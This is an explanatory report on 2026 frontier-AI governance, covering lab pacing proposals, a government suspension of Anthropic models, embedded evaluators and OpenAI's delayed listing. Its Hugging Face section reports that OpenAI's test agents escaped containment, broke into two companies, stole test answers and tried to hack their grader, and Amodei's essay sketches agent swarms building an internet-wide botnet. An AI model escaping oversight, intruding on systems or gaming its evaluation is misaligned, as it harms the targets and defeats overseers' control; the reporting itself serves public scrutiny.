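OpenAI's blueprint, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), was further from a call to slow down. In it, OpenAI reported "early signs" of recursive self-improvement and predicted that it would increase competitive pressure. OpenAI asked Congress to require risk tests, publication of safety frameworks, yearly outside audits and protection for whistleblowers. Under the proposal, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, would test the most capable models before release but could not block their release. If the center missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead. Still, OpenAI argued that democratic governments, not any one company, should decide the pace of AI.

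In *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki (2026) wanted an international organisation that could coordinate action, "including slowing frontier development when needed", but did not specify what would make slowing necessary. They also listed an automated AI researcher as one of OpenAI's three main goals, and thought AI systems might do a significant fraction of the company's research by March 2028. The Decoder found this combination awkward. Altman and Pachocki wanted the automated researcher because they thought people would need AI's help to make models safe quickly enough. That may be true, but it could also make models more capable, speeding up the development they wanted the world to be able to slow.

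### The release of Fable 5

In April, Anthropic judged its Mythos model too dangerous for general release. Nine weeks after revealing Mythos, the company released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) described safeguards that stop ordinary users from getting help with hacking infrastructure or sensitive biology.

In the intervening time, Anthropic had spent thousands of hours with the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private firms trying to defeat Fable's safeguards, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). No tester found a method that worked across a wide range of hacking tasks. Anthropic also began keeping Fable customers' data for 30 days to help detect misuse, although it expected some customers to dislike this.

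The release came eight days after Anthropic announced its draft prospectus. Nothing public shows that the listing set the date, though a strong new product helps a company that is about to sell shares. Anthropic delayed the general release of a Mythos-class model until it thought the safeguards were adequate. Within three days of the release, there was a dispute over whether it had waited long enough.

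### How the government held up two labs

On Friday 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreigner access to Fable 5 or its sister model, Mythos 5. The order also covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check customers' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, as Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explained.

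The government and Anthropic gave different accounts of the danger. An official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that another company had claimed it could get around Mythos's safeguards. The official said the government had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release, and now wanted the model locked down until the government had strengthened its own security. Anthropic replied that officials had described only one narrow method, which exposed a few minor, known flaws. It said other models on the market, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find such flaws too. Anthropic did not mention a request to wait. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a fair process set out in law and based on technical facts.

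The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic added safeguards against the reported method. Customers got the models back the next day, 19 days after losing them. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result a "fragile truce".

Two White House offices asked, rather than ordered, OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to partners the government had approved, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Axios called this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before release. That claim is consistent with the official's account of Anthropic only if the government approached Anthropic after Fable 5 was on sale.

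About 20 companies took part in the preview (Axios, *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions*, 2026). OpenAI set the public release for 9 July, 13 days after the preview began (Holmberg, *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*, 2026). OpenAI described the arrangement as voluntary (Fortune, 2026), and a June executive order had also set up voluntary early access for the government, for up to 30 days before a release. But the government had just taken a rival's best models off the market, which gave OpenAI a strong reason to agree.

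These interventions slowed deployment but left both labs free to train their next models. The order may have slowed Anthropic's research slightly, because its foreign staff could no longer use its best models, but the government gave no sign of intending that.

Restricting one company also leaves its rivals free to sell. GPT-5.5 stayed on the market while Fable 5 was offline. If Anthropic was right about what GPT-5.5 could do, the order cost Anthropic business but took little away from attackers. The government treated the two companies more evenly after its request to OpenAI two weeks later, but it had published no test that either company could have applied to its own model in advance. Anthropic was also in a wider dispute with the administration and already on a Pentagon blacklist. A legal process with published criteria would make it easier to tell a safety decision from a political one.

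The suspension weakens the idea that a lab cannot survive any delay. Anthropic went almost three weeks without its best models while preparing to go public, and in November investors still paid more than its announced price range. But the labs mainly fear losing months of development, which would be a much larger setback than a few weeks without a finished product.

### The Hugging Face incident and OpenAI's pause

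On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that AI agents had escaped from a closed environment where it was testing their hacking skills. They reached the internet and broke into at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. The agents were trying to get a higher score, and they stole answers to the test from Hugging Face. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion itself, days before OpenAI connected it to the test. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Hugging Face had already told the police by then.

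The accident involved two models: GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of the new series, and a more capable research prototype. OpenAI was testing with reduced refusals, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, so the version customers use might have behaved differently. But OpenAI never intended to release the prototype. Limits on who can buy a model, like those the government had imposed in June, could not have prevented this accident, which began inside the lab.

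Altman said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause model training, Axios reported. No public account establishes how long the pause lasted or which training runs it covered. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, Zvi Mowshowitz took Altman to mean that OpenAI had at least partly stopped work to fix the problem. OpenAI's own statement, quoted by Nolan, confirmed only that it had "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted" the prototype and that no model planned for an upcoming release had taken part in the attack on Hugging Face.

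Six weeks after the disclosure, OpenAI announced its stronger Astra model. The pause was therefore probably short or partial, unless OpenAI had already done most of Astra's training by July. Several outside experts thought the July incident might have met OpenAI's own definition of a Critical risk, which would have required it to halt development. OpenAI had not confirmed this by the end of July, and it later named Astra as its first model at the Critical level.

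OpenAI's pause, though brief, shows that a lab can stop some training without waiting for its rivals. But OpenAI had a specific fault to fix, and another company had already reported the break-in to the police. It is harder to justify stopping alone for a danger that has not yet caused an accident. The labs' employees wrote about that situation a week later.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

In a statement only a few sentences long, the signatories warned that AI's capabilities could start to advance too fast for people to "understand or control the resulting systems". They wrote that society "may need the option to buy time", but that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to back international work on the technology and rules that the world would need to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not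 ask any lab to slow down now, or specify what the technology and rules should be or when anyone should use them.

*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) contains a copy of the list from the evening of 28 July, with 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. Anthropic employed 533 of them, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62. The total reached 1,224 the next day and 1,324 by 2 August, when Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, named OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever as a signatory.

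The senior signatories included Amodei, four other Anthropic co-founders, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer and its head of AI safety both signed. Nicholas Joseph, who leads the first stage of training for Anthropic's models and would have to carry out a slowdown there, signed too. Mowshowitz noted that xAI was conspicuously missing.

Most employees had not signed the letter. Andrew Trask, whose figures Mowshowitz quoted, divided the signatures by staff numbers from LinkedIn and got 9.8% for Anthropic, 3.3% for OpenAI and 1.9% for Google DeepMind. The last figure is the least reliable, because some of Google's signatories worked outside DeepMind. Some employees may not have signed because they were busy or worried about their jobs, so these percentages do not measure opposition to the letter.

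OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement. Altman told reporters on 29 July that OpenAI had helped shape its wording and that he had discussed the need for pacing with White House officials. Meta's chief scientist signed the statement, but on the same day Mark Zuckerberg complained that rival labs' discussion of AI was "overwhelmingly filled with doom", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*.

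OpenAI also signed a letter dated 24 July that defended models with downloadable weights. The two positions are compatible but in tension, because a lab cannot withdraw such models once they are released.

Seventy of the early signatories added comments, and they disagreed about a great deal:

- Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the tools should take, and hoped they would not be "expansive or excessive".
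- Danny Sawyer of Google thought a badly designed attempt at pacing could do more harm than good, but preferred a planned attempt to one that governments improvise in a crisis.
- John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted labs to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved.
- Brandon Houghton of OpenAI warned that rules covering only public models could push the most advanced systems into private use.
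- Micah Carroll, also of OpenAI, thought the world might urgently need a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban.

Some signatories wrote directly about commercial pressure. Jon Wolverton, a Google engineer, wrote that competition seemed to make all the labs minimise their work on catastrophic risks. Grace Atwood of Anthropic wrote that safety got "momentary attention" before the race resumed. Toby Scales, who works on security at Google Cloud, did not want "the demands of capital markets" alone to shape AI. These people chose to sign and comment, so they may be more worried than their colleagues. Still, employees of both Google, which has been listed for two decades, and Anthropic, which was still private, described this pressure.

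Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic risks from AI, thought the signatories had been too timid. He objected that a phrase such as "emerging risks" could mean anything from today's security failures to human extinction. Mowshowitz agreed that the wording was ambiguous but thought this was deliberate and worthwhile, because many people would not have signed a demand to stop. With such broad wording, the number of signatures is little guide to how many signatories would support a slowdown. Congressman Josh Gottheimer backed the letter on 4 August in *STATEMENT* (2026) and called for "clear, mandatory rules", which its signatories had not requested.

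### Whether the warnings served the labs

Critics had been suspicious since June, when Tom's Hardware questioned whether Anthropic's warning was bluster. A company that calls its product dangerously powerful is also advertising its power, and both Anthropic and OpenAI were hoping to attract investors. But Anthropic's disclosures about Mythos in April also prompted the Trump administration to start supervising new models, according to Axios, and two months later the administration forced Anthropic's best models offline. Marketing also doesn't easily explain why 267 people signed the letter anonymously. Still, a company gives up almost nothing by endorsing a request for tools, so the endorsements are much weaker evidence of sincerity than an actual delay would be.

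Others suspect the large labs of wanting rules that keep competitors out. That suspicion fits OpenAI's blueprint better than the employees' letter. A large lab can afford yearly audits more easily than a small one, and OpenAI also wanted federal law to override state laws on the same risks. But OpenAI proposed aiming the requirements at the largest developers and the most capable models, which start-ups rarely build. The employees proposed no rules. A limit on the pace of frontier development would mainly restrict the leaders and let other companies catch up, so it would protect the leaders only if it also held those companies back.

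Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, criticized the bosses who signed. "It is their company. They could just stop," he wrote, as The Next Web reported. The signatories answer that if a careful lab stops alone, a less careful one will take its place. They also have a legal reason to involve the government, because competitors who agree to slow down could break antitrust law, an obstacle that Stephanie Chan of Google mentioned in her comment.

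This answers Sinofsky's argument about a full stop, but not about smaller steps. Mowshowitz argued that every lab was spending far too little on safety and would benefit from moving people and computers to it even if its rivals did not. A lab can do that without a treaty or an antitrust exemption. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic promised to do so when it endorsed the letter.

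## Anthropic's September 2026 plan to slow development

On 8 September 2026, six weeks after the employees' letter, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and explained why on X. He was 27 and had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, working on pretraining, the first stage of training a model. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote. He accused both of racing towards AI that improves itself and of "gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

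*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) set out Coxon's argument in more detail. Coxon thought the labs' safety work was too weak for the pressure they were under, though he did not call it fake. He said researchers could see the dangers but carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped. He also thought private companies should not decide alone whether to build such systems.

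Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (research on making AI pursue what its developers intend) at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, which is a personal judgement. He is well placed to know the state of his own field, and he wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment ...".

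### Why Amodei wanted to slow down

Four days after Coxon resigned, Anthropic's chief executive published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He argued that labs across the industry must improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that safety work can keep up, but he did not want them to stop training.

Amodei gave two reasons, the first of which was recursive self-improvement. He wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors, and that this could outpace people's ability to understand and control it. The second was the Hugging Face incident in July, in which OpenAI's agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the program that was grading them. Anthropic had had similar but less severe incidents, and Amodei thought every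 lab should act as if the OpenAI incident had happened to it.

His most specific fear was that in 6 to 12 months, between March and September 2027, a swarm of agents like those in July could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers). He put the possible damage at hundreds of billions of dollars, which is also the threshold for severe harm in OpenAI's safety framework.

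Parekh (2026), in *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’*, called this the testable claim in the essay and expected an answer within the year. It will be harder to test than that, because Amodei was describing what a swarm could do, and he would not be proved wrong if no swarm did it in 2027. He also assumed that agents would become more capable while staying as badly aligned as the ones in July. That may be too pessimistic, since OpenAI's newest model rarely cheated in Gray Swan's tests, though those tests used ordinary tasks rather than hacking.

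### Why now and not in 2023

Amodei thinks the pause that the Future of Life Institute requested in 2023 made little sense, because the labs had no good use for the extra time. The models of that year could not act coherently in the world or carry out significant deception or cyberattacks. Studying their alignment, he wrote, would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models do misbehave in these ways, so researchers can study the faults directly. He believes that spending an extra year or two on alignment before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

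This is a good argument about alignment experiments, but Amodei also wants more time for public debate about how society uses AI, and legislators could have started that debate in 2023. The argument also doesn't settle when to slow down, since researchers will presumably learn even more from next year's models than from this year's. Amodei favors 2026 because he believes the danger is close.

An extra year is a lot to expect from anything short of a pause. If the critical level is 12 months away at the present speed, the labs would have to work at half that speed to gain a year. If it is 6 months away, they would have to work at a third of the present speed.

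### The three steps

Anthropic committed to only the first of Amodei's three steps, letting outside evaluators work inside the company permanently. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the evaluators would have the same access as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams and could publish without its editorial control. They would check whether the company followed its safety rules, report incidents, and examine how it trained its models as well as the finished products. The July accident involved a prototype, which evaluators who see only finished products would have missed.

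In the second step, labs in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Amodei wanted regulation to cover every American frontier lab, so that none would lose customers by slowing down, with voluntary standards in the meantime. According to Parekh's summary, Amodei's preferred method is a series of checkpoints. For example, a model able to break out of the closed environments that labs commonly use for testing would need certified alignment properties before release. Amodei thought labs could get around limits on computing or on the use of AI in research more easily than checkpoints.

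A check before release would come too late to prevent accidents inside a lab, like the one in July. An earlier check, before the lab ran the model internally, would also slow development more.

The third step is an agreement with China and other authoritarian states. Amodei described four possible agreements, from the easiest to the hardest:

- a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, which he thought feasible
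- tests before release, run through a global standards body, which would be hard to enforce
- a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, modelled on the Cold War talks that limited American and Soviet missiles, which he put at the edge of what is possible
- a full pause, which he thought unlikely any time soon

He also argued that democracies can slow down only as far as their lead over China allows. He would protect that lead by keeping advanced chips out of China and stopping the theft of models. American labs could then spend each month of that lead on safety. But the same restrictions could make China less willing to sign any agreement, so the second step might make the third harder.

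### Agreement from rivals, rejection from Trump

Altman agreed within hours. He wrote that pacing had been a main topic of discussion at OpenAI in recent weeks, and said "we will do the same" about the promise to admit evaluators, as quoted by Grech (2026) in *Dario Is Right*. Musk's whole reply was "Dario is right". Hassabis also agreed, according to Trent (2026) in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, and Parekh also names Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella. Neither lists anyone from Meta. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, had publicly opposed slowing down two days before the essay appeared.

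Outsiders could check whether OpenAI admitted evaluators, but Musk made no commitment that xAI could break. News that OpenAI would delay its stock-market listing came on the same day, according to Huo (2026) in *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down*.

Grech reports that President Trump first dismissed pacing as a gift to China and then, on 14 September, called the premise a "sick conspiracy". Trump said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

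Other critics questioned Amodei's motives. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, thought his concern was genuine but secondary to his commercial ambitions: "He is not worried enough to delay going public." Karpf also noted that Anthropic was winning the race and that all the proposals would benefit it. Thompson (2026), in *Frontier Overhangs*, allowed that the labs might be sincere but argued that extra time would be strategically useful to them. Trent compared pacing to a moat.

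The suspicion of self-interest fits the second step of the plan better than the first, because the second would require rivals to accept limits, and a slowdown that binds everyone favours whoever is ahead when it starts. Anthropic had promised to take the first step whether or not anyone followed, and evaluators with the right to publish can embarrass the company that lets them in.

### How antitrust law limits agreements to slow down

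The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A lab may slow down by itself for any reason. But if rival labs agree to slow down, a court could treat that as an agreement between competitors to limit output, which judges often condemn without weighing its benefits. The companies could face criminal charges, and customers who sued successfully could collect three times their losses.

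A safety motive may not protect the labs under antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding. The society had argued that competing on price would lead to unsafe buildings, but the court refused to accept that competition itself was the danger. In 1969 the Justice Department accused American carmakers of agreeing to hold back the development of pollution controls, and the companies settled. The labs would say that, unlike the carmakers' harmful delay, theirs protected the public. After the engineers' case, they could not count on a court to accept that distinction.

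If five labs agreed on a common test for dangerous hacking skills, a court would probably weigh the benefits against any harm to competition, because the agreement would not limit anyone's output. If the same labs agreed not to train larger models before July, they would slow development more but take a much greater legal risk.

*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) had raised this problem in June, after Anthropic wrote about the option of a coordinated pause. To address it, Amodei asked for the government's help, including an antitrust waiver, a request Parekh found in a footnote. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the labs' request for an exemption "a ruse".

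Their suspicion has some basis, since companies legally allowed to discuss the speed of development could also use those talks to delay a cheaper product or shut out a newcomer. If Congress set the same limit for every lab, most of this difficulty would disappear, because the companies would not need an agreement with one another.

### Evaluators inside the labs

Anthropic carried out its first step on 15 October, when it gave six staff of the nonprofit METR employee-like access. It compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. OpenAI followed in mid-November with agreements covering four organisations. The table compares the terms announced in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

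| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Six METR staff | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Within a scope agreed with each organisation |
| Publication | Anthropic cannot veto reports | The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can request delays |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can remove confidential information |

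OpenAI has admitted more organisations than Anthropic, but Anthropic's terms for METR look stronger. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access than METR and more limited rights to publish. A request to delay publication could matter a great deal just before a launch, because a warning published afterwards can't change the decision to launch. Under Amodei's plan, reviewers would be able to say publicly when a redaction had removed something important.

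Karpf had attacked the comparison with banks a month before METR's access began. Bank examiners have power because the law requires banks to admit them and regulators can impose heavy fines, whereas a lab's evaluators are there by invitation. He also expected money to compromise the evaluators. Those paid a fifth as much as the lab's engineers would eventually apply for jobs there, and those paid the same would be taking money from people with a stake in the company. He thought the arrangement resembled Enron's relationship with Arthur Andersen, the auditor that failed to expose its fraud. Karpf also quoted the blogger SE Gyges, who wrote that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR had.

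METR has so far acted independently of Anthropic. On 20 October it published a review of the section on misalignment in Anthropic's August risk report. METR's best guess was that the risk had indeed been low as of July, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

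If the risk is low mainly because models have limited ability, each more capable model will be more dangerous unless alignment and monitoring also improve. METR's finding therefore supports pacing better than Amodei's botnet forecast does, and it comes from an organisation that doesn't sell models.

METR's review concluded that Anthropic's monitoring seemed weaker than the public evidence suggested, based on examples withheld from the public version of Anthropic's report. METR was able to say this without publishing the examples. But the review appeared only five days after Anthropic announced the new access, so METR had probably done most of the work before then. The review is therefore better evidence of METR's independence than of what its staff can learn by working inside Anthropic.

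In early November METR found that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026). The finding was awkward for Anthropic's chief executive, who had just called for a slowdown, though it may have pleased investors two weeks before the listing. It could also make rivals speed up, as news of a close competitor does in the 2013 race model. METR now has staff or agreements at both Anthropic and OpenAI, so its reports could affect how hard each company races.

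### The White House Accord

Fifteen days after the "sick conspiracy" remark, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments agreed with the industry and dated 29 September. The accord covers AI of every kind, which is what the administration means by "Super Intelligence". Amodei later wrote that it advocated steps similar to embedded evaluators across the industry.

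On 3 December, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX would form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The auditors will therefore start work a month before they have a common standard to audit against.

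Unlike Musk's three-word reply, the accord commits SpaceX to something definite. It also includes Meta and Nvidia. Nvidia's chief executive opposed slowing down, but he could accept the accord without changing his mind because neither of its two deadlines requires anyone to slow. A lab could double its speed and an auditor could still find that its controls work as written. The commitments are also voluntary, so Karpf's objection about bank examiners applies here too.

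### From inspection to speed limits

Amodei had described embedded evaluators as the key to verifying pacing commitments, but in September there were no such commitments. The first appeared on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He again rejected a pause, calling it infeasible and undesirable, but wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

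Amodei also proposed five principles for a federal law, which Lotz (2026) lists in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Three of them (risk assessments, testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators) would make the labs' conduct easier to see. The other two (broader pacing of the frontier and limits that prevent full recursive self-improvement) would restrict speed directly. Amodei wanted states to be free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and he did not want a lab's compliance to protect it from lawsuits. Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with him on both points in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

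Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It moved staff to security and monitoring, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that he would extend it if the work was not good enough by January.

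He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is almost half of a three-month lead. Anthropic also chose this delay alone, in the month it went public, which makes it hard to argue that a listed lab can never slow down by itself. However, the delay may set Anthropic back by less than six weeks, because researchers can keep improving their training methods while they wait.

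The other measure is a waiting period. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research aimed at making future models more capable. Older models can still do that research, so the wait delays the lab by less than 14 days. If the new model would double the speed of research, the lab does 7 days' worth of the new model's work in those 14 days and loses a week. If the new model would add only 20% to the speed, the lab loses just over two days. The wait slows the lab most when AI is speeding up its own development quickly, which is the situation that worries Amodei.

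Fourteen days is still very short, and Amodei himself recommended 60 to 90. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) had earlier compared the September plan to slowing a car from 90 km/h to 50 in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver ought to stop. After reading about the 14 days, he changed the 50 to 85 km/h.

Häggström assumed six more generations of Claude once self-improvement takes off. On that assumption, the wait of 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommended could add as much as 12 to 18 months, roughly the extra time he said would greatly reduce the risk. The 14-day wait that Anthropic adopted would add at most 84 days, which by this estimate is too little to achieve his aim.

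The Straits Times took the gap between the two figures as a sign that labs are under pressure to satisfy investors. That is plausible, but a private company competing with OpenAI would also have had reason to choose the shorter period. Amodei called the 14 days an experiment and said Anthropic might lengthen the wait.

He hopes rivals will copy such steps. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. OpenAI's quick promise to admit evaluators is consistent with this. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic is also racing to superintelligence so that it can set the example, which pushes its rivals to race as well.

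A rival would give up more by adopting a waiting period than by providing a few desks for outside evaluators. METR's staff should be able to check whether Anthropic keeps to its 14-day waiting period. Quick detection helps to sustain pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model, but each firm in the model holds back only if the other does. Anthropic adopted its waiting period without a matching commitment from a rival.

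## OpenAI's decision not to list in 2026

On 12 September 2026, the day Amodei published his first essay on pacing, Fortune released an interview in which Altman ruled out listing OpenAI that year. He said "right now would be an ill-advised moment to go public" because of everything happening with AI safety. According to *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* (Ma, 2026), OpenAI had a lot to do on safety and alignment, and on how the industry and governments could work together.

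Altman said OpenAI had to be able to make decisions "not obviously in the interest of our business and our shareholders". For example, it had discussed pausing when its models reached new levels of capability. Berkowitz and Phifer (2026) reported in *OpenAI delaying IPO amid AI safety concerns, Sam Altman says* that he was happy to do this work as a private company. On 29 September he told Bloomberg that OpenAI wanted to get used to a new level of AI capability "without the pressure of being a newly public company".

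A listing could have brought OpenAI tens of billions of dollars, so giving it up for safety would be a sacrifice. But if OpenAI was going to wait for a better price anyway, it gave up no money by citing safety as the reason.

### What OpenAI had planned before September

In October 2025, Reuters reported that Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, was already considering a 2027 listing, with a filing in late 2026 (Rogelberg, 2025, *Sam Altman says he’s ‘0%’ excited to be CEO*). That December, Altman said on a podcast that he was "0%" excited about running a public company and that being public might be "really annoying" in some ways. He also said that OpenAI needed a lot of capital and would at some point cross the legal limits on shareholder numbers. US law generally requires a company to report publicly once it has 2,000 registered shareholders, even if it never lists, although employees who received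 their shares as pay don't count.

By June 2026 OpenAI was ahead of Friar's schedule. It had filed its draft prospectus, hired bankers and lawyers, and aimed to list in the third or fourth quarter. Altman then told staff to expect a listing "within the next year". He wrote that progress on self-improving AI could delay it, because "technology and the world may change in surprising ways" and OpenAI might have good reasons to be private during that time. The Decoder's *OpenAI's IPO slips as Altman tells staff to expect a public offering* added that he thought the cost of computing could bring the date forward. Altman had raised self-improving AI as a possible reason for delay a month before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in.

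The New York Times gave a different reason on 25 June, citing three people involved in the discussions. Advisers had offered Altman a choice between listing in 2027 at a valuation of $1tn and listing sooner for less. He called anything below $1tn a "nonstarter", according to The Decoder's *Altman won't go public for less than $1 trillion*. The advisers worried about volatile technology shares and about SpaceX, whose shares had fallen from a peak of $202 to $153. That was still above the listing price of $135, but the advisers doubted that small investors would be enthusiastic about OpenAI.

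On 19 August Friar told employees that OpenAI "will be a public company in 2027", if not sooner, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI CFO Tells Employees Public Debut Coming by 2027* (2026). *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says* (Dina, 2026) reported that an earlier date depended on growth holding up. Three weeks later, Altman ruled out the earlier date but not a 2027 listing.

### Safety or price

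The timing suggests that price was OpenAI's first reason for not listing in 2026. The company was leaning towards 2027 before either the Hugging Face break-in or Coxon's resignation, and Friar's condition for listing sooner was about growth.

By September, however, investors were offering to buy into OpenAI at a $1.2tn valuation, according to *OpenAI eyes a private round at a $1.5tn valuation* (Dina, 2026). If Altman had been waiting only for a $1tn valuation, he could have gone ahead with the listing. He may have raised his target, since OpenAI by then thought it was worth $1.5tn. A private offer also doesn't reliably show what public investors would pay, because private investors often negotiate protections such as the right to get their money back first if someone buys the company.

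Anthropic listed in November despite facing the same stock market and the same public alarm about AI, so neither a difficult market nor general worry about safety can fully explain why OpenAI waited. The comparison suggests that OpenAI had reasons of its own. Its finances were much weaker than Anthropic's, and its safety problems were worse, because its agents had broken into other companies and its Astra model had reached the Critical level. The comparison doesn't show which of these mattered more.

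The two explanations also overlap. A prospectus published that autumn would have had to warn investors about the consequences of the Hugging Face incident, which might have led them to pay less. An "ill-advised moment" could mean that OpenAI needed time for safety work, or that frightened investors would offer a poor price. Garfinkle (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*, considered the safety fears valid but wondered whether it was easier to talk about a future apocalypse than about present concerns.

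Safety alone does not explain the new date well. OpenAI expects to list in the first half of 2027, and no reported condition ties that date to progress on safety. Amodei's forecast about botnets and OpenAI's forecast about automated research both point to major changes between March 2027 and March 2028. A company that wanted to stay private during the fastest changes in AI would plan to wait longer than nine months. Price and finances therefore probably explain most of the move to 2027, though the events of the summer may well have led OpenAI to rule out listing in late 2026.

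One of OpenAI's release decisions gives Altman's account some support. In the last week of September, while it was asking investors for $30bn, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not meet its internal safety standards. Investors might have preferred a release, though a second serious accident would also have hurt OpenAI's valuation. But the decision does not show that OpenAI had to be private to make it, since Anthropic postponed training its next model in the same month that it went public.

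At its developer event on 29 September, OpenAI also introduced Dots, an always-on agent, and a $500 subscription. It released GPT-6.2 in mid-November, about seven weeks after holding back GPT-6.1. These launches fit both explanations, because OpenAI needed the revenue whatever its reason for waiting.

Spending on safety would be a more direct test, and a large increase after September would support Altman. But the leaked figures on OpenAI's revenue, losses and cash burn don't show safety spending separately. The figure for the computing overhead of its expanded monitoring covers only one safety measure, and there is no earlier figure to compare it with.

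### Raising money without a listing

A company that postpones a listing still needs money, so OpenAI's search for private funding also fits both explanations. People familiar with the plan described the new funding as a bridge "in place of an IPO", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI targets US$30 billion in funding at US$1.4 trillion value* (2026). One said investors were leading the demand.

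By late October, investors from the United Arab Emirates were due to lead the round, and the American venture capital firm Coatue was also expected to take part. Wheatley (2026) reported in *OpenAI closing on $30B 'bridge' funding round* that OpenAI hoped to have signed agreements within about a week. Kitson (2026) reported in *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027* that the company wanted to finish the round before Anthropic's listing and to have a financial reserve in case its own listing was delayed again.

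| Date in 2026 | Money | Valuation |
|---|---|---|
| March | $122bn raised | $852bn, including the new money |
| Mid-September | Early interest from investors | $1.2tn offered, while OpenAI thought it was worth $1.5tn |
| Late September | At least $30bn sought | About $1.4tn, before the new money |
| 22 October | About $30bn sought | $1.25tn |
| 1 December | Up to $20bn sought, about $11bn secured | $1.25tn |

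OpenAI's $20 billion funding round was still open in December, and the company had given investors more time to commit, according to Financial Times reporting cited in *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk* (Faisal, 2026). A financial adviser said that none of its wealthy clients was interested and that existing investors had faced "lots of arm twisting". An investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic told the newspaper that OpenAI was the biggest loser from Anthropic's listing, though AI companies in general had also fallen out of favour by then.

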